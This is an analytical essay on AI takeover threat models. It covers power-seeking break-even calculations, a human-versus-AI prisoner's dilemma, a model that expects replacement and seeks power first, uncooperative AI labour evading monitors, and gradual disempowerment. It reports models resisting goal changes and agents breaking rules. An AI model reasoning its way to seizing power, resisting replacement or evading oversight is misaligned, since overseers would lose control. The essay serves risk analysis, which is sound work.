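Here *p* is the system's own estimate of its chance of success, *S* is the value of succeeding and *F* is the value of trying and failing. *K* is the cost of the attempt, including anything the system dislikes having to do along the way, such as lying. *C* is the value of its best cooperative option. Carlsmith doesn't give a formula, but his earlier post, *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, assumes roughly this kind of reasoning. Solving for *p* gives the break-even chance of success:

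*p*\* = (*C* + *K* − *F*) / (*S* − *F*)

Suppose the insurer's model has one modest aim, to see claims settled accurately. Full control over claims is worth 100 to it, and being shut down is worth 0. Cooperating is worth 90, because the clerks only occasionally overrule the model. Trying to take control subtracts 5, whether or not the attempt succeeds. The model breaks even at a 95 percent chance of success, so it should cooperate unless it is almost certain to succeed.

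Now suppose the AI wants to calculate as many digits of pi as possible, an aim that no amount of computing would satisfy. Controlling the world's data centres is worth 100 to it, and being shut down is again worth 0. Cooperating is worth only 2, because the insurer has it read claims instead of calculating pi. Trying to take control subtracts 1, because almost any loss is small next to what it could gain. The break-even chance of success is therefore 3 percent.

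Modest aims offer less protection if taking power is easy. When success is certain and requires no sacrifice, the inequality reduces to *S* > *C*, and the first model would take control too, because 100 is more than 90. In a well-known example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, an AI told to make at least one paperclip takes over the world so that it can keep checking that the paperclip exists. Carlsmith points out that this makes sense only if the takeover requires almost no sacrifice. Someone who wanted both a paperclip and a week with their family would not take over the world to be slightly surer of the paperclip if doing so meant a month away from home.

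The prize may also be smaller than it looks. A takeover that destroyed half the data centres would leave less to control, and a system that needed help from AI systems with other aims would have to share the prize. With two equal partners, the second model's prize falls to about 33 and its break-even chance rises to 9 percent.

### Three effects of a better model

An economic gain can change three terms in the inequality. *p* may rise because the model is more capable, *K* may fall because computing gets cheaper, and *C* may rise if people reward better work.

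The next table starts with a system that has a 30 percent chance of succeeding if it seeks power. Success is worth 100 to it, failure 0 and cooperation 40, and making an attempt subtracts 10 whether or not it succeeds. All the numbers are invented.

| Change from one model to the next | Chance of success | Break-even chance | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 50% | 20 points |
| Success becomes more likely | 45% | 50% | 5 points |
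| The attempt costs 5 instead of 10 | 30% | 45% | 15 points |
| Cooperation is worth 60 instead of 40 | 30% | 70% | 40 points |
| The first two changes together | 45% | 45% | None |
| All three changes together | 45% | 65% | 20 points |

The first two changes bring the system to break-even. If its developer also makes cooperation worth 60, the system is as far from break-even as it was originally. Whether the system moves towards break-even or away from it depends on how much of the gain goes towards its goals.

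The first two changes may come with the model whether or not anyone intends them, but somebody has to decide to make the third. There is little reason to expect that change while a system can't own what it earns. Salib and Goldstein (2026) add in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that the company also owns all of the system's time, so the system has no time off to pursue its own aims.

### A model that expects to be replaced

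Salib and Goldstein give a reason why cooperation might become less attractive as AI systems become more valuable. The more productive a system is, the more a company gains by retraining or replacing it with one whose goals are closer to its own. A company would much rather have a system whose goals overlap with its own by 80 percent than one whose goals overlap by 40 percent. If the overlap determines how much of a system's work the company can use, the second system wastes an extra $4 million if it could produce $10 million, and an extra $400 million if it could produce $1 billion.

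A system that expects to be shut down even if it cooperates has little to lose by seeking power. Cooperation then ends the same way as failure, so *C* equals *F* and the break-even chance of success is only *K* / (*S* − *F*). In the table's starting case, that chance drops from 50 percent to 10 percent, so a system with a 30 percent chance of success would do better by seeking power than by cooperating. Because such a system has little to lose, Salib and Goldstein expect threats of further punishment to deter it very little.

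They describe the resulting conflict as a game between humans and AI systems. An "attack" by humans includes shutting a system down, retraining it or controlling it completely. An attack by the AI is anything that stops humans from pursuing their goals.

| | AI leaves humans alone | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans leave AI alone** | 3,000 each | Humans 0, AI 5,000 |
| **Humans attack** | Humans 5,000, AI 0 | 1,000 each |

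Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Attacking yields 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the other side holds back, and 1,000 instead of 0 if it attacks. Both sides therefore attack and end up with 1,000 each, though each would have received 3,000 if neither had attacked. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it depends only on the order of the payoffs, not their exact size.

The game simplifies by treating all humans as one player and all AI systems as another. It also counts an ordinary shutdown as an all-out attack, though developers routinely retire old models without conflict. Salib and Goldstein accept that present systems are too weak for this kind of conflict, and that a system strong enough to overpower everyone might not need to bargain. Their argument applies to the wide range of systems between those two levels.

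### Making peace pay through trade

They propose giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, hold property and sue for harm. An AI system could then, for example, trade a cancer treatment for computing time to use as it liked. Nobody could enforce a contract in which humans and AI systems promised not to destroy each other, because the side that was destroyed could not sue. But courts can enforce small trades, and a long series of them may be worth more than a victory that ends all trade.

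With the payoffs above, trade would have to be worth more than 2,000 to each side to make peace possible, since peace would then bring in more than the 5,000 from a successful attack. Even then, peace wouldn't be guaranteed, because a side that expected an attack would get 1,000 by attacking too and 0 by staying peaceful.

Trade also has to last long enough to outweigh the temptation to attack, which would take more than 20 months if trade were worth 100 a month. A model that expected its developer to replace it after four months, and cared only about what it could do itself, would expect only 400 from trade. Frequent releases could therefore weaken the incentive to cooperate even if each model were only slightly better than the last. A system that could leave property to a successor with the same aims would have more reason to wait.

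Trade also requires people to have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein argue that people might have something to sell for longer than many expect, even if AI systems became better at every task. The systems' time could be so valuable elsewhere that they would still gain by paying people for some of the work. This principle, called comparative advantage, implies that some trade could continue, but not that the trade would be worth 2,000 to a system that could take what it wanted.

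### When power shifts faster than agreements

People could instead promise not to shut a system down. Salib and Goldstein doubt such a promise would be credible, because nobody can guarantee that people will still honour it once systems are far more capable.

Political scientists have studied the same problem between states. In James Fearon's bargaining theory of war, two sides can fight over resources or divide them. If each side has an even chance of winning and war would destroy a fifth of the resources, each can expect 40 percent of the original amount from fighting, so both do better with any division that gives each more than that. War should therefore be avoidable if they agree on their chances of winning and trust each other to keep the deal.

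Goldstein argues in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that both conditions could easily fail between humans and AI systems. Benchmarks are poor evidence of who would win a conflict, so the two sides may disagree widely about their chances. If each put its own chance of winning at 70 percent, each would demand at least 56 percent of the pot, and no division could satisfy both.

A side that is getting stronger is harder to trust, because it may demand new terms later. Robert Powell's work, which Goldstein cites, shows that this can lead to war even if both sides fully know each other's strength.

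Suppose humans and AI systems divide 100 units now and another 100 later. The winner of a war now would take both amounts, but the war would destroy a fifth of the total. Humans have a 90 percent chance of winning today, so fighting would give them an expected 0.9 × 160 = 144 units. If they wait, they can get at most all 100 units now plus whatever they can negotiate later.

If the AI systems' chance of winning rises from 10 to 50 percent in the meantime, they can demand 40 of the second 100. Humans could get up to 160 in total, which is better than fighting. If the chance rises to 90 percent, the AI systems can demand 72, and humans can get at most 128. Humans would do better by attacking at once, even though both sides would prefer a lasting deal. In this example, attacking becomes the better choice for humans if the AI systems' chance of winning will rise above 70 percent.

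Gradual shifts in power may be safer. Goldstein cites a 1996 argument by Fearon that rational opponents may still be able to avoid war by bargaining if power shifts continuously. Sudden jumps are more dangerous, as are fast shifts, which leave the weakening side little time to find allies or build up its strength. Goldstein expects both from AI, because some abilities appear abruptly as developers scale up training, and AI systems may speed up their own improvement.

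The shift in power between chances to renegotiate therefore matters more than the gain from any single model. If a developer releases a model every two months but lawmakers revise the rules only every two years, they must respond to the gains from 12 models at once. At 14 or 15 ECI points a year, those gains would total 28 to 30 points, nearly twice the gain from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.8.

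Both humans and AI models could lose by waiting. The developer has a reason to restrict the next model early. A model that expects to be replaced by a stronger one with different aims also has a reason to seek power before then, because that may be its best chance of succeeding.

Some compromises would also change the balance of power, for example by weakening an AI system that accepts an off-switch or strengthening one that wins the right to improve itself. Goldstein compares this to two countries bargaining over high ground that would give either of them a military advantage. He suggests limiting how fast capabilities grow, which would give both sides more time to adjust but reduce the economic gain.

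### A model of uncooperative AI labour

The argument so far has assumed an AI system that compares its options. Control could also erode because misbehaviour spreads from one generation of models to the next, even if no system plans it. *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?*, by the research group EleutherAI, summarises the group's mathematical model of that process.

The model divides the AI labour that goes into building future AI into cooperative and uncooperative work. Uncooperative work is work that a good later audit would flag as misbehaviour and that tends to pass the same behaviour on to later systems. In slightly simplified form, the amount of new uncooperative work is

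(1 − *f*) × (*l* × *G* + *s* × *U*)

*G* is the work done by humans and cooperative AI, and *U* is the work done by uncooperative AI. *l* is leakage, the rate at which cooperative work accidentally produces uncooperative systems, and *s* is how well uncooperative work reproduces itself compared with cooperative work. *f* is the share of misbehaviour that developers have found and fixed. *f* rises as people and cooperative systems build better monitoring, and falls as AI work becomes harder to follow and uncooperative systems learn to avoid detection.

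EleutherAI's model starts with 5 percent of AI labour uncooperative, leakage of 6.2 percent, *s* at 1 and *f* at about 28 percent. Humans initially do five times as much work as AI, so nearly all new misbehaviour comes from leakage. As AI takes over the work, uncooperative systems' ability to reproduce themselves matters more. As evasion improves, *f* falls, and the uncooperative share settles at about 25 percent. By the model's equations, the share would settle at about 16 percent if *f* stayed at 28 percent.

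EleutherAI treats a share above 10 percent as high risk, though it admits this threshold is somewhat arbitrary. When it drew the uncertain inputs at random from plausible ranges, the share was below 10 percent in 35 percent of the runs. The next table shows single changes that would bring the central case below 10 percent.

| Input | Central estimate | Change that keeps the share below 10 percent | Basis for the estimate |
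|---|---|---|---|
| Leakage | 6.2% | About half as much | Inferred from observed misbehaviour |
| Self-reproduction | Equal to cooperative work | At least 30% less effective | Mostly an assumption |
| Evasion compared with monitoring | Evasion twice as effective | About three times as much monitoring | Judgement |
| Speed of fixing known misbehaviour | Halves in about four months | About six times faster | Scores in Anthropic's audits |

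Changes in the other direction can lead to a takeover in the model, with nearly all AI labour becoming uncooperative. More leakage or better self-reproduction causes a takeover more readily than better evasion does. Fixing problems more slowly than in the central case can also be enough to cause one.

The data barely constrain these inputs. EleutherAI puts the observed rate of misbehaviour at 2.5 percent, based on OpenAI's monitoring of deception and Google DeepMind's simulated tests of sabotage. It then doubles this to 5 percent, assuming that developers catch half of all misbehaviour, though the evidence it considers would allow that share to be anywhere from 30 to 90 percent. It sets the advantage of evasion at 2 but has no strong reason to rule out 10.

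A more serious weakness is that the model treats all observed misbehaviour as if it could reproduce itself. EleutherAI acknowledges that this isn't true today but expects it to become closer to the truth. If only a tenth of misbehaviour passed itself on, uncooperative work would settle at around 1.5 percent of AI labour. The 25 percent figure is therefore more useful for showing what researchers need to measure than for predicting where AI is heading. David Johnston, the main author, also relied on AI systems to gather most of the evidence and derive the mathematics, which is another reason to want an independent check.

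EleutherAI assumes that faster growth speeds up cooperative and uncooperative work equally, so smaller gains per generation would delay the outcome without changing the final share. In practice, slower growth might also improve the outcome, because investigations and new laws take time no matter how fast AI labour grows.

### Whether AI systems have long-term aims

Current AI systems may have no stable long-term aims. If the claims model's behavior favors accuracy in one conversation and speed in the next, there is no fixed *S* or *C* to compare. METR found agents breaking rules to finish the task at hand, which fits this view.

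Carlsmith thinks existing agents meet many of his conditions for agency and motivation, but finds it hard to judge whether their goals extend far enough into the future. An agent with ten minutes to finish a piece of code, for example, has no time to break into extra computers and use them. He expects many useful tasks to be too short to make large-scale power-seeking worthwhile, and he sees no strong commercial reason to build systems that care about the indefinite future.

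Some customers will nevertheless want a system that can help a company grow over five years or manage a retirement portfolio. Long-term aims could also arise by accident, for example if a system trained to avoid harm came to care about harm in the distant future. Salib and Goldstein cite experiments in which models resisted attempts to change their goals. The situations were artificial, so the experiments are weak evidence about ordinary use, but they show that current models can behave this way.

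The objection is probably right about most systems in use today, but it is much less reassuring about the systems companies are trying to build. METR's time horizon doesn't measure how far ahead a system's aims reach, only how long a task takes a person. An insurer could earn the same amount from a model that settles claims 20 percent faster as from one that pursues a five-year growth target, but the second is more likely to have longer-term aims than the model it replaced.

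## Whether small gains per generation limit leverage

Even if a new model has long-term aims, it may be too weak to act on them before people notice. This is the idea behind the most common argument that small steps are safe. The argument has four premises:

- Each new model is only slightly more capable than the last. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expects this because developers can usually build a somewhat worse version of a technology first, and a somewhat worse version of a very powerful AI would already have large effects.
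- Weaker models fail first, so developers can correct their faults before stronger models arrive.
- People can defend themselves with models nearly as strong as the ones that threaten them. The economist Robin Hanson, who defended gradual progress before Christiano did, expected many developers to advance together by trading and copying improvements.
- The effects of AI spread only as fast as companies and institutions adopt it. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend this view under the name "AI as normal technology".

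### How fast gradual progress can be

Christiano calls gradual progress a slow takeoff, which he defines as world output doubling over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within one year. Even a slow takeoff would therefore require average growth of about 19 percent a year for four years, roughly six times the present rate. He gives a fast takeoff about a one in three chance, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

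*A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* gives an example in which AI can perfectly replace human workers and its output triples every year. The next table shows the numbers, with human output fixed at 100.

| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 101.2 | |
| 1 | 3.7 | 103.7 | 2.4% |
| 2 | 11.1 | 111.1 | 7.1% |
| 3 | 33.3 | 133.3 | 20% |
| 4 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
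| 5 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

Growth in the first year would look normal. Total output falls just short of doubling over the first four years, so this path narrowly misses Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff, even though AI output triples every year. With a new model every four months, each one would raise AI output by 44 percent. The result depends heavily on the tripling. If AI output only doubled each year, total output would never quite double within a single year.

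Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy also assumes no sudden jump. He estimates that AI would take about five years to go from 20 percent of cognitive tasks to all of them. When he allows for uncertainty in his inputs, the estimate falls to a median of about three years, or nine generations at one every four months. The transition takes less than ten months in a tenth of his simulations and more than 12 years in another tenth. Davidson thinks AI at the end of this transition could very likely disempower humanity permanently if it wanted to.

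Small gains also compound without accelerating. If productivity rises 20 percent four times a year, it slightly more than doubles in one year and grows 8.9-fold in three. Whether people can keep up depends on how much they get done in that time.

### How long it takes to fix a fault

When someone finds a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to ignore its restrictions, the developer can usually patch it in the next version. A textbook by CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, suggests that developers could keep doing this in a slow takeoff. In a fast one, they might have to fix every such weakness before release, because a system could become too powerful to modify safely.

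The relevant gain is the total improvement in models between a fault's first appearance and its repair. If each generation multiplies capability by *g*, generations are *m* months apart, and detection and repair together take *T* months, capability grows by a factor of *g*^(*T*/*m*) in that time. The table assumes a new model every three months.

| Gain per generation | Gain during a 3-month cycle | Gain during an 18-month cycle |
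|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.05x | 1.3x |
| 20% | 1.2x | 3.0x |
| 50% | 1.5x | 11x |

If a new model arrives every three months, people who update safeguards every three months can cope with gains of 50 percent per generation more easily than people who update them every 18 months can cope with gains of 20 percent. Suppose safeguards designed for one model work only on models up to twice as capable. With updates every three months, each generation could be up to 100 percent better than the last. With updates every 18 months, the limit would be about 12 percent, because the gains from six generations would compound between updates. The factor of two is hypothetical, because nobody appears to have measured how much more capable a model can become before existing safeguards fail.

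There is little evidence on how long real cycles take. Developers can patch some jailbreaks quickly, but EleutherAI estimates from Anthropic's audits that known misbehaviour halves about every four months. At that rate, an eighth of it remains after a year, when the models in the example are twice as productive. Detection can take longer than repair. If a regulator examines models once a year, a fault may go unnoticed for almost 12 months. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) warns that annual assessments will be too slow to inform decisions if transformative capabilities emerge in the late 2020s, and recommends following several indicators in real time instead.

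For small gains per generation to limit leverage, weaker models also have to fail where people can see it. Suppose a system would gain from seeking power only if its chance of success were above 50 percent. A model with a 45 percent chance would behave well. If the next model were 20 percent more likely to succeed, its chance would be 54 percent and it would make the attempt. Its developer would have no earlier failure to learn from, even though the two models are nearly the same.

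This assumes that the systems judge their own chances accurately. Weaker systems would presumably often misjudge their chances and get caught, and METR has already found agents breaking rules to finish hard tasks. Developers will therefore probably see plenty of clumsy misbehaviour but get less warning of careful misbehaviour.

### When defenders share the fault

Suppose the insurer has three AI models check every payment, and each misses one fraudulent payment in ten. If their mistakes are independent, one fraud in a thousand gets past all three. If all three are copies of the same model, they miss the same frauds, and one in ten gets through.

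Even a small shared weakness lets many more frauds through. If 5 percent of frauds exploit a weakness that all three models share, and the models make independent mistakes on the rest, about 5.1 percent get through. This is about 50 times as many as if all their mistakes were independent. Making the models better at catching the other frauds would hardly lower the 5.1 percent.

Shared faults are likely because a few developers supply most of the leading models and train them in similar ways. Growiec and Prettner (2025) also point out in *The Economics of p(doom)* that software, unlike a human brain, can be copied perfectly and run on all available hardware. Every copy of a model therefore has the same faults.

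The most serious fault that AI systems could share would be a common aim. Christiano himself has described a disaster in which automated systems fail together. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo says that perhaps the most plausible catastrophe is a version of this in which powerful AI systems decide it is time to act together against human control. If models meant to defend against those systems joined them, they would add to the threat.

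Defence with slightly weaker models can work if somebody pays for a variety of safeguards. Defenders can usually afford more computation than an escaped system, and they can combine models from several developers with older models whose behaviour they know well. They can also use checks that don't involve AI, such as a fixed limit on the size of payments, which has none of a language model's weaknesses.

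### Whether a small lead grows or closes

If one company, country or AI system gets far enough ahead to have a decisive strategic advantage, the others cannot defend themselves, however good their models are, though the leader may choose not to use its advantage.

Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that gradual progress could produce such an advantage. He thought a 30-year technological lead during the Industrial Revolution would plausibly have let one country dominate the rest. If AI makes progress 10 to 100 times as fast as it was then, a lead of about four months to three years might be enough. Leads of that length are fairly common in technology, and he thought a company could hold one for a few years by keeping its discoveries secret.

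He later found a mistake in the last step. Suppose the leader knows 100 ideas that its rival doesn't, and the rival gains 100 ideas a year, so it is one year behind. If public research then speeds everyone up tenfold, the rival gains 1,000 ideas a year, and the leader's 100 secret ideas keep it only about five weeks ahead. To stay a year ahead, the leader would need 1,000 secret ideas.

The lead needed for dominance would also shrink, from 30 years to three. A one-year lead before the speed-up and a five-week lead after it are both a thirtieth of the lead needed at the time. A speed-up can therefore make a small lead decisive only if the leader keeps much of the speed-up to itself.

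Kokotajlo still thinks this could happen. He expects it would probably be enough for a single company to do 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. The company wouldn't have to defeat a government in war, he adds, because it might take it over through lobbying and activism. Christiano accepts that a major country could pull decisively ahead but is more doubtful about smaller organisations such as companies.

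AISI reports a lag of four to eight months for open-weight models, which gives some idea of how quickly leads close today. That lag is one or two generations at the recent pace of releases, or roughly 5 to 10 ECI points, so rivals and defenders who can't buy the newest model are not far behind.

But if the lag stayed the same in months, faster progress would widen the capability gap. At the recent trend in time horizons, a model six months behind the frontier can handle tasks about two fifths as long as the best model can. If horizons doubled twice as fast, it could handle tasks only about a seventh as long. The published lag also leaves out models that developers use internally before release, so their real lead may be longer.

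*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), written for RAND, an American policy research organisation, examines when a lead would grow by itself. It models two competing economies with AI that can replace all human labour. The leader may have better AI, use it more widely and own more hardware. The follower narrows these gaps by imitating the leader and investing. Feedback widens them, because using AI provides experience that improves it, better AI is adopted more widely, and higher income pays for more hardware.

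If the leader has enough hardware and the gaps in technology and use would both shrink without feedback, its lead still grows when

learning from use × spread of better AI > catch-up in technology × catch-up in use

All four are yearly rates. If each gap would shrink at 20 percent a year without feedback, the right side is 0.04. With both feedbacks at 0.25, the left side is 0.0625 and the lead grows. With both at 0.15, it is 0.0225 and the lead disappears. The condition doesn't include the size of the initial lead, so a small lead grows or closes under the same conditions as a large one, though it takes longer to become extreme.

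Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with inputs drawn from wide ranges. The lead tended to close in only about a fifth of them, whether the leader's head start lasted three months or two years. In about half, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. A small advantage per generation is enough to produce a gap that large. An economy that grows 8 percent more than its rival every four months builds a 100-fold gap in 20 years.

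These shares are poor evidence of how likely such an outcome is, because they depend heavily on the ranges Sytsma chose. For example, he drew the technology gap's own yearly growth rate evenly from −0.30 to 0.50. When this rate is positive, better AI directly helps the leader pull further ahead, as in an intelligence explosion, and the lead grows whatever the other inputs are. This assumption therefore made the lead grow in about five eighths of the simulations, which account for 96 percent of the cases in which the gap reached 100-fold.

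The simulations are more useful for comparing responses. In the cases that reached a 100-fold gap, Sytsma let the follower restrict the leader's access to chips and slow its investment in hardware once the leader was five times richer. The strongest version of this response prevented the 100-fold gap in 93 percent of the cases without an intelligence explosion, but in only 12 percent of those with one. Acting earlier raised the 12 percent to about 25 percent. So a small lead is much less worrying if it comes from wider use and investment than if AI is already accelerating its own improvement.

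Sytsma assumes that AI stays under its owners' control, so the leverage in his model belongs to a country or bloc, not to an AI system.

### Losing influence without a jump

There is good evidence that adoption takes time. Most executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues had seen no effect from AI, and AI researchers expect a long delay even after the technology is ready. In a 2023 survey that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The 69-year gap is a very rough guide, because the forecast for full automation was 48 years earlier than in the previous survey, and changes in wording can shift such answers by 10 to 15 years.

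Slow adoption can also move decisions from people to AI, so it isn't necessarily safe. Jan Kulveit and colleagues called this process gradual disempowerment in 2025. People lose influence through many small handovers, each of which makes sense to whoever agrees to it. The process doesn't require any model to be much better than the last, or any AI system to plan anything.

Growiec and Prettner describe an economic pressure to hand decisions to AI. Companies do so to cut costs and gain customers, and a company that would rather keep people in charge may have to follow competitors that don't. They think the pressure may be strongest in warfare, where waiting for a person to decide slows reactions. Their argument is about incentives, and they don't measure how many decisions people have already handed over.

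Suppose the insurer's staff hand over 10 percent of their remaining decisions to AI every three months. After three years, they make 28 percent of the decisions they once did, and after five years 12 percent. Each step saves a little money, and the insurer could easily reverse any one of them, but to reverse them all it would have to hire and train most of its clerks again while competing with insurers that still relied on AI.

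The main objection is that owners, voters and courts would still be in control. Shareholders can replace a company's managers, voters can replace a government, and courts can enforce limits on what AI systems may own or decide. Four American states have already banned AI personhood, before AI systems could make much use of it. A gradual handover also gives people more time to object than a sudden one would.

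*On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* answers that people have lost control if they hold it in name but can't exercise it. Kulveit and colleagues add that companies and states have served people's interests partly because they needed people's work. If AI does the work, that reason weakens, and people's votes and shares may give them less influence in practice than on paper.

Legal control is still very useful as long as people can bear the losses from using it. An insurer that keeps enough trained clerks to work without the model for a month can switch it off when something looks wrong, while one with no clerks left has the same legal right but might go bankrupt by using it. The law can also ease the competitive pressure to let clerks go. If every insurer has to keep trained clerks, none loses business to a rival by doing so, although this is harder to arrange between countries.

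Smaller gains slow the handover of work to AI systems, because a company won't reorganise for a saving that doesn't cover the cost. But the gains add up while it waits. If handing over claim approvals pays only once models are 50 percent better than today's, and each generation is 20 percent better than the last, an insurer will turn down the next two models and adopt the third.

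## Whether AI could gain power before the economy shows it

An insurer that waits for the third in a series of AI models before reorganising gets no extra output from the first two. Those two may still be better than their predecessors at writing software, persuading people or breaking into computers, but the insurer's accounts wouldn't show it. The same could be true of output figures for the whole economy. Kokotajlo argued in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020) that humans could permanently lose control to AI before growth in world output noticeably accelerates, which he takes to mean reaching roughly 9 percent a year or more.

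### Why power could come first

Kokotajlo assumes that faster economic growth would come from better AI, because he sees little else that could cause it within about twenty years. A loss of human control would also come from better AI. But the two may require different abilities, and each would follow after its own delay. Unless both the abilities and the delays happen to match, one will come first, possibly by years.

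Kokotajlo thinks the loss of control would probably come before faster worldwide growth, partly because of cost. To raise growth worldwide, AI has to do many people's jobs for less than they earn. But a single very capable system might be enough to guide a political faction, even if it cost $1 million a day to run, or $365 million a year. That is less than a thousandth of a percent of world output.

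Taking power may also be quicker than producing large economic gains. Companies have to design new products, test them and build factories, while established competitors try to keep them out. Wars and political struggles are sometimes over sooner. Cortés, for example, conquered Mexico in two years. An AI system might not have to fight. If its main opponents were a small group of worried researchers, it would only need to persuade officials that its safeguards worked, and many respected people would probably be saying that anyway.

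Some of his scenarios don't require an AI system with aims of its own. A company that dismisses the risks could use its models to win the public argument. Persuasion tools could damage public debate so badly that governments never agree on safeguards. Rival superpowers could keep their best AI secret, so that it never reaches the wider economy.

Kokotajlo calls the list a brainstorm and accepts that growth could come first. Having many scenarios makes it more likely that at least one happens, but he doesn't make a similar list of ways growth could speed up early, so the length of his list is weak evidence about which will come first.

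He also notes that by 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies and dominated the oceans. Yet world output was still roughly following its earlier trend, and growth picked up strongly only around 1850. Christiano has compared a slow takeoff to the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed. At that speed, the 150-year gap would shrink to between 18 months and 15 years.

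Christiano objected to this comparison, and Kokotajlo takes the objection seriously. Growth had begun to rise in some places by 1700. Britain's population, a rough guide to output at the time, grew by an estimated 0.39 percent a year between 1500 and 1700, compared with 0.14 percent in the previous five centuries. But growth in Spain, which conquered Mexico and Peru, rose only from 0.11 to 0.13 percent, so someone looking for economic warning signs there would have seen little change.

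### When it is too late to prevent a takeover

In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, Kokotajlo argues that the day AI systems firmly hold political control matters less than an earlier point of no return, when people who want to reduce AI risk lose most of their ability to do so.

In two of his examples, AI systems have not yet taken any power. In the first, a developer has safely contained a superhuman system, but nobody knows how to align it, meaning how to give it aims that people would accept. Other developers will soon release their own versions, and there isn't enough time to convince them of the danger. In the second, fairly weak AI systems have spread through the economy and earn so much money that nobody can win support for slowing down.

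Suppose a takeover happens four years after the point of no return, and growth speeds up two years after that point. People watching the growth figures would then have two years' warning of the takeover, but they would already be two years too late to prevent it.

The point of no return is hard to date, even in hindsight, because it depends on what people would have been willing to do. It may come very late if governments would shut down data centres after a bad scare, or it may already have passed if no evidence would persuade them to. Kokotajlo adds that people could lose influence gradually over several years, in which case no single date would be right.

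### Objections and replies

A version of *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* on the Center on Long-Term Risk's website answers several objections, the simplest being that every measure is imperfect and GDP is at least concrete. Kokotajlo replies that he would rather have a vague definition of a slow takeoff that captures what matters. He proposes defining it by five conditions before the point of no return: small failures give warning, the leading systems differ from one another, many people are worried, several groups share the lead, and the world is already changing in strange ways.

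These conditions can fail to track economic growth. In one of his scenarios, all five hold, but new technology takes years to spread, so growth jumps from 3 percent to 300 percent a year without output first doubling over four years. In another, a government-backed project suddenly produces human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. A working year of 2,000 hours would cost $20 million, so the system replaces few workers and growth rises gradually, but it is clever enough to neutralise its opponents.

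An objection that is harder to answer is that AI can be useful in many more ways than it can seize power, so economic growth should speed up somewhat before AI can gain power. Kokotajlo replies that AI would have to automate an unusually large share of human tasks, perhaps 30 percent, to speed up growth, and by then it might also have the abilities for at least one route to power.

The strength of this reply depends on how many abilities each route requires. If AI had mastered a random 30 percent of tasks, the chance that it had all three abilities needed for a given route would be only 2.7 percent. With ten independent routes of this kind, the chance that it had the abilities for at least one would be about 24 percent. Real abilities aren't random or independent, and the ones that matter for power may be among the easier ones. But without some reason like these, the reply doesn't show that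 an early loss of control is more likely than not.

Christiano still expected growth to speed up first, according to Kokotajlo's later review of his own essay. He thought AI products would take far less time to develop than past products, so companies could put a model to use in the months or years before a substantially better one arrived. This seems plausible for software but less so for factories or hospitals. If a company takes 18 months to adopt a model and developers release a new one every four months, four newer models will be out by the time the company finishes.

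### How output statistics can miss a large change

Statisticians remove the effect of price changes when they measure growth, so they must choose which year's prices to use. Suppose a small economy spends $1 billion a year, including $40 million on translation. AI then raises the number of translated documents tenfold, and competition cuts the price by 95 percent.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
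| Documents translated | 40,000 | 400,000 |
| Price per document | $1,000 | $50 |
| Spending on translation | $40 million | $20 million |
| Spending on everything else | $960 million | $960 million |
| Translation's share of spending | 4% | 2% |

At the old prices, the economy's output has grown by 36 percent. At the new prices, it has grown by 1.9 percent, because translation's growth counts for less now that translation is cheaper. Many statistical offices update the prices every year. If the change took place evenly over five years, their method would show total growth of about 7 percent, or a little over 1 percent a year.

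The low figure is reasonable, since people who pay $50 for an extra document probably don't value it at $1,000. But the figure measures what the documents are worth to buyers, while an AI system's leverage depends on what the system can do.

Work inside an AI company is even harder to see. Statisticians usually value the research a company does for itself at its cost, which is mostly salaries and equipment. If a developer's models made ten times as many discoveries with the same staff and chips, measured output wouldn't change until the developer had something better to sell.

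Adoption adds a further delay and can even lower output at first. Matthew Barnett made this supporting point in a comment on Kokotajlo's essay. He quoted the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who write that technologies such as the steam engine and the computer required costly restructuring, so they may have reduced output and employment at first.

Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* defines a "diffusion gap" as the time between when AI could do 90 percent of knowledge jobs and when it actually does half of them. It gives a 25 percent chance that the gap is under three years and a 50 percent chance that it is under ten. With a new model every four months, a three-year gap would span 9 model generations and a ten-year gap would span 30.

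Some of the delay may be deliberate. The forum post *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of “slow takeoff”* discusses the view that governments will keep AI from changing industries such as housing and medicine. It also raises the question of which statistics would have shown computers replacing typists. The number of employed typists would have shown it, but people would have had to know in advance to track that job.

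### Narrow and broad capabilities

The narrow acceleration that Cunningham and colleagues describe could also leave little mark on output. It rests on a distinction between narrow capabilities, which help to improve AI algorithms, and broad ones, which raise economic output. Better algorithms improve both, but only the narrow ones help to find the next improvement. The condition for self-sustaining progress, *a* + *b* × *c* × *d* > 1, therefore depends on narrow capabilities alone. Broad capabilities accelerate as well only if

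*a* + *b* × *c* × *d* + *q* > 1

The added term *q* describes how the benefit to broad capabilities changes as algorithms improve. If *q* is −0.3, each 1 percent rise in algorithmic efficiency makes broad capabilities 0.3 percent less responsive to further rises.

The developer's research can accelerate while its customers see progress slow down. Suppose the original terms add up to 1.2 and *q* is −0.3. Once algorithmic efficiency has risen tenfold, it is growing 58 percent faster than at the start. But broad capabilities respond to efficiency gains only half as strongly as before, so they are growing 21 percent more slowly.

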